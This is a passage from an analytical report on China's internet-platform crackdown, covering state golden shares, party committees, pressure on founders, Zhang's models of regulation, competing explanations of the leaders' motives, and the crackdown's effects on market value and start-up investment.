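The contrast with 2021 supports the more plausible version of the reluctance claim, that governments rarely discipline valued firms when they have much to lose. The NPPA kept its 2021 rule, which moved share prices by a few per cent, but abandoned the 2023 draft, which wiped out as much as a quarter of a company's value. The two cases also differed in other ways. By late 2023 the government was trying to revive private investment in a weak economy, whereas it had let the licence freeze that began in 2021 run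 for nine months even though that affected games for adults.

China has continued to extend its restrictions on minors. The CAC's draft guidelines of September 2026 would require under-16s to use a special minor mode for social networks and for AI services that may affect their thinking, according to Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026).

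## State shareholdings, party committees and pressure on founders

The authorities announced their fines, app removals and gaming limits. They could also influence a company from inside, through a small shareholding, a party organisation among the staff, or pressure on the founder. These methods leave little public record, although company filings document some of the shareholdings well. Much of what people say about pressure on founders rests on unnamed sources or on the timing of events.

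### How a golden share works

A golden share is a small state shareholding, often 1%, that carries a board seat or a veto. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a *Financial Times* story in the NZ Herald. The corporate-data company Sayari (2026) traces the shares to an order the CAC issued in 2017. The researcher Angela Xiao Wu, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), sees them as part of an exchange in which platforms "conceded certain decision-making powers to the state" to get the news they needed from state-controlled media.

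The state usually buys its share in a Chinese subsidiary or affiliate, not in the parent company that foreign investors own. The social media company Weibo is the best-documented case. Because China restricts foreign ownership of internet content businesses, Weibo's Cayman Islands parent owns no shares in Beijing Weimeng, which holds its news licence. Four employees of Weibo or its controlling shareholder, Sina, own 99% of Weimeng and have signed contracts that give Weibo control by letting it vote their shares, buy them or take them as security. According to Weibo's *Form 20-F* for 2025, a company called WangTouTongDa bought the other 1% in April 2020. It can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain content decisions and some future fundraising. It has not signed the employees' contracts, so Weibo has none of these rights over its shares.

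WangTouTongDa paid RMB10.7 million, which values Weimeng at about RMB1.07 billion, or US$150 million. Weimeng and a smaller affiliate brought in 86% of Weibo's US$1.76 billion revenue in 2025. The price is very low for a business of that size, even allowing for the five years between the two figures. Weimeng passes much of its income to Weibo's subsidiaries under contract, so its shares are worth little as an investment. The buyer must have wanted mainly the rights attached to them.

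In its filing, Weibo calls WangTouTongDa a "third-party" shareholder and does not describe it as part of the state. But Egypt Independent lists Weibo, the video app Kuaishou and the news services 36Kr and Qutoutiao among the content companies in which government entities took 1% stakes between 2018 and 2022.

### The stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and Douyin, sold 1% of a Beijing subsidiary to WangTouZhongWen for RMB2 million (KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*). The subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao, as Yang and Goh (2021) reported from business records. The buyer's owners are the state broadcaster China Media Group, the Beijing city government's investment arm and a fund controlled by the CAC, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). ByteDance's corporate chart, which Fortune (2023)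 examined, also shows the state's 1% stake.

Alibaba has two such shareholders. Public records reported by Sawt Beirut International show that the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought into a unit of Alibaba's video site Youku. A company under the CAC's fund bought into another subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* dates that purchase to December 2022, while the NZ Herald dates it to 4 January 2023.

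| Company and unit | Holder of the 1% | Date | State-appointed director | Known or reported powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo: Beijing Weimeng | WangTouTongDa | April 2020 | One of three, not named in the filing | Veto over certain content decisions and some financing |
| ByteDance: Beijing ByteDance Technology | WangTouZhongWen | Registered 30 April 2021 | Wu Shugang, one of three | Reported veto over Douyin's editor-in-chief |
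| Alibaba: Youku Film and Television | Investment vehicle of Zhejiang Media Group | September 2022 | Jin Jun | Unclear |
| Alibaba: Guangzhou Lujiao | WangTouSuiCheng | December 2022 or January 2023 | Zhou Mo | Unclear |

The powers at ByteDance described in a student brief from GW Law all concern content. A state-appointed director has the right to chair a "content safety committee", and a shareholder can veto the appointment or dismissal of Douyin's editor-in-chief. The director, Wu Shugang, used to supervise online commentary for the CAC. The *Financial Times* reported that Wu also had a say over business strategy, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*. Unnamed people told the same newspaper that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's Youku and its web browser, UCWeb. The CAC has a mid-level official called Zhou Mo, but nobody has confirmed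 that this is the director at Guangzhou Lujiao.

Published accounts describe these powers in much more detail than any use of them. A veto can influence managers even if it is never used, because they may avoid proposing an editor whom the state's director would reject. This influence is plausible but hard to measure.

The golden shares look like an extension of China's long-standing control of the media to companies that had become major publishers, and were not a product of the crackdown. Weibo's state shareholder arrived six months before regulators halted Ant's listing. According to a Reuters report cited by The China Project, the parties agreed on the ByteDance stake in late 2019. Media reports cited by Sayari present that stake as a response to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business, but the attempt began well after that date. The Alibaba stakes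 fit the pattern because they are in its entertainment business, which Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* puts at about 4% of the group's revenue, and not in the marketplaces that SAMR had fined.

A company can also negotiate which part of its business the state's representative joins. An unnamed person told BNN Bloomberg that ByteDance had arranged for the state's investment to go into its Beijing subsidiary rather than the holding company, which includes TikTok. The state's director therefore has a formal role in only part of the group.

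### What party committees do

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any company with at least three party members. Large companies often have a committee overseeing many branches. These organisations have no formal power over a private company's management, but they can influence it in other ways. Aifang Ma's *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (2024) describes how these organisations recommend party members for management and technical jobs, monitor content moderation, and pass employees' opinions and grievances to local party offices.

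Companies also benefit from having a party organisation, which can simplify applications for bank loans and put executives forward for China's consultative assemblies, where they can meet officials and propose policies. Zhou Hongyi, president of the security-software company 360 Group, joined the national consultative assembly in 2018. In 2022 he proposed digital security services for Chinese cities, a market in which 360 has an advantage over its competitors.

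Aifang Ma searched for party organisations at the 100 leading Chinese internet companies of 2020 and found them at 76 of the 89 private ones. Fifty-seven of the 76 had set up their first one in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping came to power. The data come from company websites and news reports, so the other 13 private companies may have had organisations they did not publicise. The count does not show whether party organisations change company decisions. Ma cites some evidence that they influence appointments, noting that 46% of senior managers at one gaming company, 37 Interactive Entertainment, were party members, but ambitious managers may join the Party for their own reasons.

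The evidence of influence over content is better. Weibo set up a party committee in 2015 under pressure from party bodies in Beijing and placed party members in content-moderation jobs. At NetEase, a team guided by the party committee checked news during the party congresses of 2017 and 2022 and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. NetEase's director of public affairs nevertheless told researchers in 2023 that the party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. The director had a reason to play down its role, because NetEase also has to reassure American investors and regulators.

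Senior managers ran the party organisation at 76.7% of the 722 internet companies that the authorities considered important, according to a 2021 official account cited by Aifang Ma. This arrangement gives the Party a contact at the top of the company, but it also lets management decide how much attention the company pays to the Party. Before Xi took power, managers who led party organisations often put profit first and simply repeated leaders' speeches. Ma argues that the organisations have since gained power.

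Some of this activity is mainly a display of loyalty. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, studied a policy that required state-owned companies to write the Party's role into their corporate charters. Between 2015 and 2018, about 10% of listed state-owned companies failed to comply, while nearly 6% of private companies adopted such clauses voluntarily. These private companies tended to have political connections, which suggests that they wanted to signal loyalty or maintain a relationship. The clauses also varied widely, and a clause in a charter does not show who makes the decisions.

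CNAS (2019) reported that party representatives in foreign-owned companies had sometimes demanded input into layoffs and promotions, and that German businesses had warned they might leave China if such interference continued. A Chinese founder whose licences, customers and staff are all in China cannot make that threat as easily.

### Pressure on founders

Jack Ma disappeared from public view after the regulatory interview of 2 November 2020. He next appeared on 20 January 2021, in a video address to rural teachers. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by more than 8% that day, which shows how much investors had worried about what might happen to him. The authorities never announced a charge against him or said they were holding him. Bloomberg reported that the government had advised him to stay in China, but its source was one unnamed person. Ma later spent long periods abroad, so if he was under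 a travel restriction, it did not last. He gave up voting control of Ant two years after the video.

Several other founders stepped back in 2021. Colin Huang resigned as chairman of Pinduoduo in March, saying he wanted to do research in food and life sciences. In May Zhang Yiming announced that he would step down as chief executive of ByteDance, saying that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager. Su Hua did the same at Kuaishou in October. The resignations and the stated reasons are public, but the claim that officials forced these founders out is inferred from the timing. Huang had already given up the chief executive's job in July 2020, before the crackdown began. The founders may have seen how Ma was treated and decided that it was safer to attract less attention, without any official contacting them.

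Chinese law lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving the country on grounds that include national security. They do not have to publish these bans, so outsiders usually learn of one only from the person affected or an anonymous source. Detentions of senior executives at listed companies are easier to document because the companies have to explain the absence to shareholders. In February 2023 the investment bank China Renaissance announced that it could not contact its founder, Bao Fan, who had helped arrange several of the largest Chinese internet mergers. It later said he was cooperating with an investigation. In November 2023 the game-streaming company DouYu said that police in Chengdu had arrested its chief executive, Chen Shaojie. Both cases came after the main campaign had eased, and neither company linked the detention to it.

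Pressure on individuals works quickly and can frighten people who have done nothing wrong. But it is a poor way to change a particular business practice, because the authorities do not say what the person did or what others should do differently. A new chief executive can also continue the business unchanged. Alibaba's marketplaces, Douyin and Pinduoduo all kept running while their founders were absent from public view or no longer in office.

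### The "common prosperity" pledges

"Common prosperity" is Xi's term for a more equal distribution of wealth. On 17 August 2021 he chaired a party meeting that called on rich people and companies to give more back to society. The next day Tencent pledged RMB50 billion to the cause, on top of the RMB50 billion it had committed to social programmes in April. Alibaba announced on 2 September that it would spend RMB100 billion by 2025.

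Each company promised RMB100 billion. This was about a fifth of Tencent's 2020 revenue, and five and a half times Alibaba's antitrust fine. The companies published the amounts themselves, and no public order required them to pay. The timing makes political pressure very likely, especially for Tencent's second pledge.

Comparing the pledges with the fine overstates their cost. Alibaba could spread its spending over more than four years, whereas a fine is due at once. It also chose the projects, which included support for small businesses, technology investment in poorer regions and better insurance for couriers and other gig workers. Some of this spending could bring in new merchants and customers, or replace spending Alibaba would have made anyway. Such a pledge transfers money to causes the leadership favours without requiring the company to stop doing anything.

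### Control or symbolism

Some analysts see golden shares and party committees as means of control. The analyst Alex Capri told Egypt Independent that the shares were about "surveillance, censorship and policing capabilities from the inside out". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises the US Congress, wrote that party committees in effect give the Party "a seat at the table". Others argue that much of this is for show, because companies adopt party clauses to signal loyalty and executives say the committees stay out of business decisions.

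There is fairly strong evidence of control over content. The state's rights at Weibo and ByteDance cover what appears on the platforms and who edits it, and party members help to moderate posts. There is much less evidence of control over commercial conduct. Alibaba had a party organisation from 2000, and Jack Ma is a party member. Yet the company forced merchants into exclusive deals for five years, and SAMR had to investigate and fine it to end the practice. The party organisation either did not know about the practice, even though Galanz had complained about it in public, or could not or would not stop it.

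State directors also depend on what managers tell them. A board seat provides access to information and sometimes a veto, but not the technical skill to judge what a company is building. Sayari notes that the state can choose its directors without regard to their private-sector experience. A director who has supervised online commentary can recognise an article the Party would dislike, but would need engineers, access to the code and time to run tests to find out why a recommendation algorithm promotes certain videos or what a new system will do once millions of people use it. The CAC can send in specialists, as it did at Didi, but it does not need a shareholding to do so.

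These links do not protect companies from regulators either. Angela Huyue Zhang (2022) points out in *China's golden tech grab* that the CAC already had an indirect stake in Full Truck Alliance when it opened its review of the company in July 2021. She also warns that state ownership brings a risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. A 1% stake bought for RMB2 million gives the state almost no financial reason to go easy on a company. But Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state investors now supply much larger sums to Chinese technology ventures, including AI and chip companies. When the state has that much money at stake, officials who restrain a company also put the state's investment at risk.

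## How China's leadership decides to act, and why policy swings

The Party's leaders started the crackdown, and the ministries followed. By 2020 most of the large internet companies had housed party organisations for years, and a few also had state directors, but these did not cause the crackdown. In her 2022 article and her book *High Wire: How China Regulates Big Tech and Governs Its Economy* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang gives the fullest account of why the leaders waited so long and then moved so fast.

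### Five features of Chinese regulation

Zhang's 2022 model has five parts, whose initials spell HAPPY.

| Feature | Whom it describes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | The whole system | Leaders delegate to regulators, who answer upwards |
| Adaptability | The top leaders | They shift between growth, social stability and nationalism as circumstances change |
| Parochialism | Regulators | Each agency protects and extends its own field |
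| Pliancy | Companies | They obey orders while working to shape them |
| Yelp | Users, merchants and workers | They have to make a noise before anyone listens |

Hierarchy matters most in Zhang's account, because the other four partly result from it. The top leaders are powerful but are generalists with little time, so they leave the detail to the ministries. Officials there owe their promotions to their superiors and watch closely for signs of what the leaders want.

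When the leaders want growth, a regulator who restrains a successful company risks appearing to oppose national policy. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, made officials even more cautious, because any new initiative might turn out to be a mistake. The companies lobby for lenient rules. Their users seldom complain formally, because each has usually lost only a small sum, and censors limit what they can say in public. Bad news therefore reaches the leaders slowly, a delay Zhang calls an information lag.

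When China's leaders see a looming crisis as a danger to stability, they stop delaying and signal a change in policy. Every agency that had held back then has a reason to prove its loyalty. Few companies challenge officials in court, so little stops an agency from going too far.

### The years of tolerance

In 2015 the State Council launched "Internet Plus", a plan to modernise older industries with cloud computing, data and online services. Zhang told The Wire China that Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, had first proposed it. Ministries and local governments quickly issued measures of their own. From 2018 the government used its annual work reports to call for "accommodative and prudential" regulation of the new industries. It was still doing so in May 2020, five months before Jack Ma's speech.

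Companies learned to start a service first and seek approval later. The PBoC recognised online payment companies in 2010, six years after Alibaba set up Alipay. It began to limit Yu'e Bao, Alibaba's money-market fund, in 2017, four years after its launch. The PBoC had at first welcomed Yu'e Bao as a way to liberalise the financial market, so not all of the delay was neglect.

Alibaba and Tencent also made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authorities. Many internet companies used the same contractual structure as Weibo, and officials feared that reviewing their mergers would imply that the structure was legal. SAMR did not review such a merger until April 2020.

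The E-Commerce Law of 2018 is the best example of lobbying. Early drafts stressed regulation over development. Internet companies responded by funding academics' projects and conferences, and Alibaba and Tencent got reports to Xi and the premier, Li Keqiang, who agreed that the law should help the industry grow. After five years and four readings, the legislature passed a version that dropped or softened many of the stricter duties. The Cyber Security Law, by contrast, took only one year to draft, because the leaders saw it as a matter of national security and wanted it quickly.

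Zhang also describes two kinds of go-between. Investors from politically connected families gave officials a reason to leave a company alone. Former regulators and academics told companies what officials were thinking and argued the companies' case. In a China Leadership Monitor interview, the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei likewise says the companies built their "digital kingdoms" in a relatively free environment, though she considers the state the stronger partner.

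This evidence shows that regulation was lax, but it only partly supports the information lag. The ministries knew about the problems. JD.com had complained to the antitrust authority about Alibaba's exclusive dealing, which began in 2015, and officials had responded with weaker laws whose fines companies could treat as a cost of business. The leaders had also seen the harm neglect could do in peer-to-peer lending. The number of sites matching borrowers with individual savers grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, while it remained unclear which agency was responsible for them. One of the largest, Ezubao, was a fraud that cost more than 900,000 people almost RMB50 billion, and victims protested in 34 cities.

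No leader can have missed that. Xi and Li had also heard directly from Alibaba and Tencent about the E-Commerce Law. The information that reached top leaders was probably one-sided as well as slow, and they had reason to prefer the companies' version because they wanted the growth.

### Campaign-style enforcement

The PBoC had more reason to worry than other agencies, because it would have to rescue the financial system if a large lender failed. Zhang told The Wire China that the PBoC had learned from two private groups with opaque ownership: Anbang, an insurer, and Tomorrow Group, which controlled the failed Baoshang Bank. The PBoC was already drafting stricter capital rules for financial technology companies in 2018.

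After Ma's speech, a newspaper affiliated with the PBoC published commentaries over three days that rebutted him point by point. Zhang believes the regulators also stopped withholding information at this point and reported the matter to the top leaders. The commentaries are good evidence that the central bank wanted a confrontation. How the leaders reached their decision is less certain, because that part of the story comes from anonymous sources.

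The government then began campaign-style enforcement, a burst of action by many agencies at once after the leadership signals a priority. The Party developed the method before 1949, when it had no state institutions and relied on mass movements to carry out its policies. Later leaders used it against crime, pollution and corruption. A campaign can overcome the inertia that hierarchy creates, because officials who do nothing during one look disloyal.

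A campaign also gives agencies a chance to take over each other's responsibilities. In January 2021 the central bank published draft rules that mentioned breaking up dominant payment companies, although the Anti-Monopoly Law did not allow a break-up for abuse of dominance and SAMR, the market regulator, enforced that law. In May eight ministries summoned ten ride-hailing and delivery companies and urged them to charge drivers and merchants less. SAMR's antitrust bureau gained a higher rank in November 2021 and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. That change could outlast the campaign, whereas earlier campaigns had little lasting effect because companies expected them to pass.

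The severity was uneven, however. SAMR reviewed old mergers that companies had failed to report, but it could fine them at most RMB500,000 each, and it did not undo any of the deals. In July 2021 it let Tencent buy Sogou, China's second-largest search engine, without conditions. Its draft antitrust guidelines of November 2020 would have let officials skip defining a market in difficult cases, but the final version three months later dropped that provision. Lobbying evidently still worked on technical questions. Agencies over-enforced more often where they could act by a quick order, such as removing an app, than where they would have had to reorganise an industry.

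### The dynamic pyramid

In *High Wire*, Zhang compares Chinese regulation to acrobats who form a human pyramid on a tightrope. This "dynamic pyramid" has three features. Hierarchy describes the structure, much as in the earlier model. Volatility describes the process, which moves from leniency to crackdown and then to easing. Fragility describes the results, because heavy intervention frightens investors and causes unintended damage that the leaders are slow to notice.

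Fragility helps explain why a crackdown ends and the next lenient period begins. Zhang told The Wire China that the games regulator had not expected the market to react so violently to its draft spending rules of December 2023. Earlier drafts had already circulated among lawyers, and the agency mainly wanted an achievement to report by the end of the year. But investors who had lived through 2021 took any negative news badly. After a reaction like that, she argues, officials avoid acting, and new problems can build up.

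Yukyung Yeo's review of *High Wire* describes this feedback differently, as a loss of market confidence that becomes a justification for more intervention. The games case supports Zhang's version, because the regulator withdrew its draft.

Yeo also doubts Zhang's claim that the CAC lacks capacity, because the agency is close to the Party leadership. However, an agency can have great authority but few specialists. The CAC had Didi's main app removed from app stores within two days of announcing its review, then took more than a year to list the company's violations.

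Mei Ning Yan (2025), reviewing the same book, regrets that Zhang collected more than 1,000 court judgments but made little use of them. Yan finds the word "regulation" misleading for a system that rests on command, and recalls that police in China could take control of an online company's office by unplugging its broadband. Yan also notes that Zhang stops short of criticising Xi, whom Yan considers the mastermind of the crackdown. The evidence from Alibaba and NetEase does not fully support Yan's further claim that party branches directly control companies' main decisions, which would leave regulators with little to do.

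A more serious weakness is that the pyramid describes how policy swings better than when it swings or whom it targets. Zhang also applies it to the Covid lockdowns, the property market and the one-child policy. A model that fits so many reversals after they have happened is hard to disprove unless it also specifies how serious a problem must become before the leaders act. To explain why the leaders chose these companies in late 2020, we need an account of their motives.

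### Four explanations of motive

The leadership's stated aims are consistent with several motives. On 15 March 2021 Xi chaired a meeting on platform companies. The official summary, translated by Pekingnology, described the industry's role as positive and gave development and regulation equal importance. It also called for preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital", bringing all financial activity under supervision, protecting social stability and investing more in core technology. Writers on the crackdown have mostly treated one of these concerns, or a political struggle that no official document would mention, as more important than the rest.

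| Explanation | Expected targets | Expected timing | Expected reason for easing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue regulation | Companies that cause the most harm, whoever owns them | When the harm is clear and the rules are ready | The companies comply |
| Political control of private power | Private companies and founders with independent influence | After a challenge to official authority | The companies submit |
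| Conflict within the elite | Companies whose investors belong to rival networks | Before a Party congress | The rivals lose, or the congress is over |
| Steering towards hard tech | Consumer internet companies | When dependence on foreign technology looks dangerous | Money and staff move to chips and similar fields |

Some observers think the crackdown was overdue regulation and that China was catching up with Western efforts to restrain monopolies. Zhang, who describes this view in the ProMarket excerpt from her book, leans towards it herself, and told The Wire China that the government had "very strong, legitimate reasons" in every case. The content of the measures supports her. SAMR punished Alibaba and Meituan for the same practice, and the 30% lending rule covered other platforms besides Ant. That rule and the data laws also remained in force after the campaign eased, which is consistent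 with an attempt to fix a lasting problem.

This does less to explain the timing. Exclusive dealing, risky lending and careless handling of data had developed over different periods, yet the authorities acted on all of them within nine months. The political scientist Minxin Pei also objected in The Strategist's *China's pro-monopoly anti-competition crusade* (2021) that Alibaba's competitors imposed the same exclusivity and that China had worse monopolists. SAMR answered the first point when it opened its case against Meituan in April 2021. The second still stands, because state-owned companies did not face a comparable campaign.

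**Political control.** Pei (2021) argues that the different treatment of state and private companies shows that the motive was political control. Pei expected the crackdown to strengthen the Party's security in the short term but weaken it later by harming the economy. Andrew Collier, who wrote *China's Technology War*, also thinks the authorities saw the influence of technology entrepreneurs as a threat. A Hoover Institution essay (2023) treats economic policy as part of Xi's wider aim of keeping the Party from sharing the Soviet Union's fate.

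Ant and Didi fit this explanation best. Regulators halted Ant's listing ten days after its founder insulted them in public, and the CAC acted against Didi two days after the company listed against its advice. The easing fits too. Zhang says the competitive landscape had hardly changed after the crackdown, so the authorities were evidently willing to stop once the companies obeyed, even though the industry was still concentrated.

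Meituan's case does not fit well with the idea that the aim was to punish defiance. In May 2021, soon after SAMR began investigating the company, its chief executive, Wang Xing, posted an ancient poem about an emperor who suppressed dissent. Investors took it as a protest, and Meituan lost US$26 billion in market value in two days. Yet SAMR fined Meituan a smaller share of its sales than it fined Alibaba, which had thanked the regulator.

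Earlier cases do not settle what motivates the leadership. Institut Montaigne's *Influence without ownership* cites Wu Xiaohui, the former chairman of Anbang, whom a court sentenced to 18 years in prison in 2018 for financial crimes. The institute interprets such cases as action against critics and an attempt to control resources. Zhang cites Anbang as the PBoC's lesson in financial risk. Both interpretations can be right, since a badly run insurer with a powerful owner threatens both savers and officials.

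**Conflict within the elite.** Another theory links the crackdown to political manoeuvring before the Party's congress of October 2022. Its best evidence is a hidden stake in Ant that was traced to a former leader's grandson. But well-connected families had invested throughout the industry, so almost any target would appear to confirm the theory, and it doesn't explain the limits on children's gaming. Vice-Premier Liu He also signalled that the crackdown would ease seven months before the congress, when a struggle over posts should have been most intense.

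The China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, whom Zhang quotes in ProMarket, also stress the congress, but their explanation does not require a feud. They suggest that Xi's administration wanted to let officials "demonstrate their loyalty and competence". This fits the number of agencies that joined in and resembles Zhang's own account of why regulators overreach, but it does not explain why the leaders chose internet companies.

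American sanctions on the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE had alarmed Beijing about China's dependence on foreign technology. In December 2020 *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, criticised internet companies for fighting over group purchases of groceries and told them to aim higher than selling cabbages. Zhang argued in *Fortune* (2021) that antitrust law gave the government leverage to push companies towards hard tech.

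The government's wish to redirect these firms was real, but it doesn't explain the individual cases well. Ant's listing would have been a triumph for Shanghai's new technology board, and Alibaba was already designing AI chips in 2019. Much of the spending that Zhang lists as a response to the government's wishes also came before the campaign. In the spring of 2020, Tencent announced US$70 billion for digital infrastructure and Alibaba announced US$28 billion for cloud computing. In the first half of 2021, with the campaign under way, Alibaba promised another US$1 billion for developers and start-ups, and Meituan raised US$10 billion for delivery robots and driverless vehicles.

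Zhang has since become more doubtful about the results. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, she said the crackdown had perhaps widened the gap with the United States by shrinking the companies that were supposed to close it. This suggests that the leaders had not planned the campaign mainly as an industrial strategy, though steering could still have been a motive, since governments often misjudge the effects of their policies.

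Regulators' long-standing concerns best explain what they demanded of the companies, while a perceived challenge to authority best explains the timing of the action against Ant and Didi. Steering probably influenced which businesses the leaders were willing to let shrink. The tutoring order doesn't fit any of the four explanations neatly and had more to do with worries about inequality and the cost of raising children.

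### Which threats moved the leaders

Even in the lenient years, the CAC controlled political content, and Zhang told The Wire China that some of ByteDance's apps were suspended around 2018, during the boom. After drivers murdered women who had used Didi's car-sharing service, public outcry led Didi to close the service, and city regulators ordered better checks on drivers. Both companies were among China's most successful at the time, but their value to the economy did not protect them when the problem was political speech or a major public scandal.

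Officials tolerated slower, less visible harm for much longer. Merchants put up with exclusive contracts for five years. Food-delivery companies set deadlines so tight that couriers had frequent traffic accidents, yet central ministries issued guidelines on couriers' pay and conditions only in July 2021, when the campaign was already under way. In both cases officials had the authority to act earlier, but acted when the leadership's priorities changed.

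China's leaders were reluctant to restrain their national champions while they saw the companies chiefly as a source of growth, but much less so once they saw a threat to financial stability, national security or their own authority. A company's value to the state affected how long the state waited to act, but a company could lose its protection within days. Under the same system, a harm that causes no protests, embarrasses no officials and does not threaten savers' money might continue for years.

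Waiting also makes the eventual remedy less effective. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang argues that the antitrust authorities should have acted much earlier to stop Alibaba and Tencent from buying up other companies. The two had since gained so much market power that she thought changing the competitive landscape would be extremely difficult.

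## What the crackdown cost, whom it spared and why it eased

Investors in Chinese internet companies took their heaviest losses in the third quarter of 2021, eight to eleven months after regulators halted Ant's listing. The combined market value of 176 listed companies fell that quarter by more than RMB5 trillion (US$781 billion), or 27%, to RMB13.6 trillion. Caixin's *Record $781 Billion Wiped Off Chinese Internet Companies’ Market Value* (2021) reports these figures, which came from a research institute under the industry ministry. The previous record quarterly fall was 11.7%, at the end of 2018.

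### What the five trillion yuan measures

The size of the loss depends heavily on the starting date. At the end of September 2021, the sector was worth 19.5% less than a year earlier, which implies a value of about RMB16.9 trillion at the end of September 2020, five weeks before the Ant decision. Measured from then, the loss was about RMB3.3 trillion. This lower figure understates the damage because the 2021 total includes Didi and other companies that listed after September 2020.

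The authorities opened the Didi review, issued the tutoring order and tightened the gaming limits in that quarter, so regulation was probably the main cause of the fall. The institute also blamed "pandemic flare-ups and other uncertainties", but did not estimate how much each contributed. The threat of removal from American exchanges does not explain every case. Kuaishou, whose shares trade only in Hong Kong, lost 57.2%, more than Didi (44.7%) or Alibaba (35.3%).

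When Chinese shares plunged again in March 2022, regulation was one of several worries for investors. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that China's stock markets had performed worse than any except Russia's since the invasion of Ukraine, and that investors feared further regulation, American delistings and a wider economic split with the United States. Fortune (2022) also cited fears of American sanctions over China's pact with Moscow and of lockdowns spreading through the major cities. Caixin's *China Vows to Keep Markets Stable and Resolve Property Risks* (2022) listed the property market among the causes of the fall.

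Lockdowns and a property slump hurt almost every Chinese company. Unlike the event study of Alibaba, the RMB5 trillion figure does not account for wider market movements, so it probably overstates what the crackdown itself cost shareholders that quarter.

### Fewer start-ups near the platforms

Shareholders' losses harm the state only indirectly. A fall in the number of new companies would harm it more directly, and in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues looked for such a fall. They studied SAMR's guidelines of 7 February 2021, which were meant to increase competition in markets where the largest platforms were strong. If the guidelines worked, more founders and investors should have entered those markets.

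Rong and colleagues collected 19,196 start-ups and 16,984 investments from the 12 months before the guidelines and the 12 months after, and sorted them into 168 industries. In 41 of these industries, six platform firms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD.com) had a strong presence through their main business, a subsidiary or a stake in a large company. The other 127 industries served as the comparison group. The researchers left out the six firms' own investments, so the figures reflect how attractive each industry was to other investors.

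| Monthly average per industry | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 platform industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
| New companies, 41 platform industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
| New companies, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

If investment in the platform industries had grown as it did elsewhere, they would have attracted about 4.6 investments a month. They attracted 3.1, about a third fewer. The same calculation for new companies gives a shortfall of about 27%.

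The paper's headline results are smaller, at 26.73% fewer investments and 18.72% fewer new companies. The researchers ran a difference-in-differences regression on logarithms and read the coefficients, −0.2673 and −0.1872, directly as percentages. The usual conversion, e^coefficient − 1, gives falls of about 23.5% and 17%. Their separate model designed for counts implies falls of about 34% and 28%, close to the simple averages.

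Several checks support the finding. The two groups of industries had moved together in the five months before the guidelines. A gap in investment opened in the first month, and a gap in new companies followed about two months later. When the researchers picked 41 industries at random 500 times, the results averaged close to zero. Dropping six education industries, which the tutoring order might have affected, barely changed the investment result.

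These checks cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the rest of the crackdown. The 12 months after February 2021 also included the fine on Alibaba, the Didi review and the gaming limits, all in industries where the six firms were strong. The estimate is therefore better evidence about the crackdown as a whole than about the guidelines alone. It also covers only a year, and new competitors may take longer to appear.

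The method would also double-count investment that moved from one group to the other. An investor who gave up on online shopping and backed a factory-software company instead would lower the first group's count and raise the second's. Across all 168 industries, investments rose by about a quarter, from roughly 630 a month to 780. The study is therefore good evidence that investors avoided the platforms' markets, but not that China lost venture investment overall.

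The platforms also withdrew as investors. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance closed its strategic investment department the next month. These withdrawals reduced the platforms' influence over other companies, as the guidelines intended, but also removed some of the most likely buyers of successful start-ups. Rong and colleagues conclude that the guidelines weakened competition.

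The researchers had excluded 16 industries from the main sample because the state had consistently supported them under "Made in China 2025", its 2015 plan for advanced manufacturing. The plan includes robots, aerospace, new materials and new information technology. When the researchers put these industries back, the estimated fall in investment was slightly smaller, at about 21%, and the fall in new companies was nearly the same. The exclusion therefore did not create the result, but the main figures leave out the industries the government most wanted to promote.

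### Record funding and the turn to hard tech

Venture investors put a record US$130.6 billion into China in 2021, up about 50% from US$86.7 billion in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown*. They stopped investing in the summer but resumed within weeks. Much of the money now went to hard tech, meaning chips, robotics, industrial software and similar fields that Beijing ranks above consumer internet services.

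The Japan Times reported that Chinese chip start-ups raised US$8.8 billion, more than six times as much as American ones. Biotechnology received US$14.1 billion, ten times its 2016 total. The founder of Pix Moving, a self-driving vehicle company in Guiyang, said investors who used to question the cost of the business now argued only about the price of its shares. Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing fund, planned to put all the money it raised in 2022 into deep tech and life sciences, up from about 10% in 2010.

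The record total overstates the benefit. Chips and biotechnology together received less than a fifth of it. Investors were also competing for companies in the few sectors they considered safe, which pushed up valuations. Higher valuations raise the total without any more companies getting funded. Some joked about "PPT companies", start-ups with nothing to offer but a PowerPoint presentation.

The shift had begun before the crackdown and accelerated in 2018, when Washington banned exports of American technology to ZTE and the company had to shut down large parts of its business. The crackdown then made consumer internet companies look risky by comparison. Whether or not the leaders had planned it, the economy as a whole did not lose venture money, so the campaign hurt them less than the stock market losses suggest.

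### The selection problem

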